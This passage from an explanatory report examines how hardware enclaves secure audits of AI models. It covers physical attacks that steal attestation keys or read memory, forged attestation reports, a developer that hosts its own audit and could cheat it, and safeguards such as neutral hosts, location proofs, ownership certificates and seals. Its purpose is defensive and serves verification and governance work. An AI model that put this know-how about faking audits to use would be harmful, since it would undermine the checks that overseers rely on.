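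Customers could easily have expected protection from physical attacks. Goodin found that NVIDIA claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Anthropic described enclaves that include protections against physical attacks. He counted more than a dozen other organisations that gave similarly confusing, misleading or false assurances. The Confidential Computing Consortium's exclusion of long, invasive attacks on the chip doesn't cover TEE.fail, which takes minutes and doesn't involve opening the chip.

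### Whether a guarded building is enough

Supporters of enclaves answer that the enclave protects against the host's software and administrators, while the building's locks and guards should keep attackers from attaching a device to the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction, argues that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model.

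Large cloud companies guard their buildings well. The Ritual engineer's review describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An attack there would involve several people, any of whom might reveal it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) treats the data centre as a disinterested party that everyone can trust, because it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own customers than it could gain.

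This argument is much weaker when the developer owns the data centre, as Google did in the 2026 trial. The guards then work for the company under audit, which has a stake in the result if a bad one could delay a product worth billions. Chuang and colleagues point out the same mismatch in other services, which use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator even though the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security.

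A large developer that cheated would still need help from staff who could reach the machine and control its software, and being caught would damage it more than failing most tests. The enclave also keeps out the many administrators who can log in remotely. That may be enough for a routine audit whose result has modest consequences.

Others doubt that any company's guards are sufficient. KU Leuven notes that maintenance staff or a government agency could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. HD Moore, a security researcher, told Goodin that anyone who expected private computing in untrusted data centres should reconsider. The Ritual engineer says that a government could order a cloud company to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. The review cites more than 11,000 US national security letters in 2023, but these are demands for records, so the number is little evidence of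 how often a government could make a company tap its own servers.

In a 2026 analysis, Gloria Z considers the case with the highest stakes, in which inspectors check data centres under a treaty restricting AI development. Gloria Z wrote it for a fellowship run by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has proposed such a treaty. The data centres would belong to the states or companies under suspicion, which would have physical possession of the machines and perhaps also intelligence services and influence over a chip maker. Gloria Z calls today's enclaves "unacceptably vulnerable" to physical attacks, side channels and software bugs when facing such opponents, and describes stealing keys through predictable encryption as one of the easier attacks.

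But Gloria Z calls enclaves' security problems "numerous and fixable" and argues for investing in the technology, partly because commercial demand for private AI already pays for much of the work. A harder problem, according to the analysis, is that only a few companies create and certify the chips' keys, and outsiders cannot inspect how they do it.

Both sides largely accept the same experiments but disagree about which attackers the enclave must stop. A reader of the Ritual engineer's review asked whether its advice was simply to trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer replied that these companies can currently keep attackers from getting physical access to the machines, but conceded that government orders remain a threat. An auditor could accept that answer when testing a product but reasonably reject it when verifying a treaty.

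### Safeguards for the building and the machine

No single safeguard deals with both a forged report from another machine and tampering with the machine that runs the test.

| Safeguard | Stops a forged report from another machine? | Stops tampering with the test machine? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral host | Only if the parties can confirm that the machine is the host's | Makes it less likely | Insiders and government orders |
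| Tamper-evident enclosure | No | Reveals it afterwards | Someone may have stolen the key before sealing |
| Proof of location | Yes, if the link between the reports holds | No | The parties must trust whoever owns the site |
| List of approved machines | Yes, unless the key came from a listed machine | No | The parties must trust whoever signs the list |
| Key revocation | Only after someone discovers the theft | No | The theft may leave no trace |
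| New hardware | Yes, if it protects the signing keys | Yes, for attacks on the memory bus | Suitable server chips may be years away |

A neutral host has no stake in the result, which removes the strongest motive for faking it. Microsoft was the neutral host in the 2024 trial. It would be a less obvious choice for testing a rival's most valuable model, because the host could use a physical attack to steal the weights. Moving the test out of the developer's building therefore protects the auditor and the user but exposes the developer to theft.

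The parties also need to know that the machine is at the neutral site. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement". According to the Ritual engineer, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone could run it on an Intel server at home and produce a report that looks as if it came from Google's cloud.

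Google's Confidential Space service, which hosted the Gemini trial, is different because Google signs the final attestation. The auditors therefore depended on Google, but its signature also gave them some evidence of where the test ran. If they had checked Intel's report themselves instead of using Google's signature, they would have needed other evidence of the location.

#### Proving where the machine is

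Rezabek and colleagues propose a system that links the enclave's report to a second report from a TPM (a security chip on the server) or a virtual TPM. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and matching measurements in the two reports show that both came from the same machine. The team built a prototype on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's reports lacked some of the measurements the method needs.

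Sakurai objects that TPMs have flaws of their own and that a TPM report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. The delay is irrelevant to an audit, but the extra flaws are a fair concern. Rezabek and colleagues point out that even if the link between the two reports failed, the parties would be no worse off than with ordinary attestation.

#### Listing approved machines

Sakurai's own proposal relies on each processor's unique identifier. The organisation that runs a site signs a certificate for every processor there, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation matches one of these certificates. A key stolen from another machine would fail this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. In tests, the check added about five milliseconds.

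Intel had already proposed something similar for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. In the forum post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announces the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers. These endorsements are a practical response to forged attestations, but they don't change the memory encryption.

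Both proposals depend on who signs the certificate. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, so a certificate from the developer would add little to an audit in the developer's building. Bronk and colleagues allow someone other than the owner to sign, so an inspection body could visit the site and certify the one machine that will run the 400 conversations.

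The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, already uses human witnesses to match processors to physical locations. Its members vote on additions to a shared register. This process is too slow for thousands of servers, but an audit may need only one server.

#### Resetting, sealing and watching the server

A tamper-evident seal shows whether someone has opened the server since the inspection, but not whether someone stole the attestation key earlier with a device they could have since removed. On Intel servers, a factory reset gives the machine a new identity, so reports forged under the old identity no longer match a current ownership certificate. The inspector should therefore check the hardware, watch the reset, certify the new identity and only then seal the case.

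A broken seal would show the user that someone may have read the memory, but it could not reverse any theft. The 400 conversations need only minutes of computing on a fast GPU, so an inspector could stay beside the server until the enclave has erased everything. Representatives of the developer and the auditor could both watch. This would be impractical for an everyday AI service but would take little effort for an occasional audit. Watching the server would not stop attacks through the host's software.

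#### Withdrawing stolen keys

The manufacturer can revoke a key once someone discovers that it has leaked. Revocation may take time, so Sakurai's design lets the organisation withdraw its own certificate immediately. Neither step helps until someone notices the theft, and the key in the TEE.fail experiment came from a machine with a perfect status.

Short-lived certificates limit the damage from an attack even if no one detects it. Intel's tool makes ownership statements valid for five years by default, but Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods. A certificate for the audit could expire the same day.

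#### Changing the hardware

Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors. Those processors will therefore stay vulnerable for as long as they are in service.

Software can hide repeated values by storing a changing counter beside every piece of data. The researchers suggest a 64-bit counter for every 64 bits, which doubles the space needed. A user's memory and 200 questions are small enough for this, but the parties would have to adapt every program that handles them, including the tokenizer and the encryption library. Model weights are less exposed once they are in the GPU's sealed memory, but they normally pass through the processor's memory on the way.

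A lasting fix needs processors that can change the encryption with every write and detect old data across a whole server. Some researchers want to go further. The Ritual engineer describes a four-year programme to build chips that regenerate their keys from tiny physical irregularities in the chip instead of storing them, so that probing the chip would tend to destroy the key. Gloria Z favours open chip designs, which outsiders could check for mistakes and backdoors, and notes that some commercial products already contain open security components. Outsiders would still need a way to confirm that the factory had built the published design.
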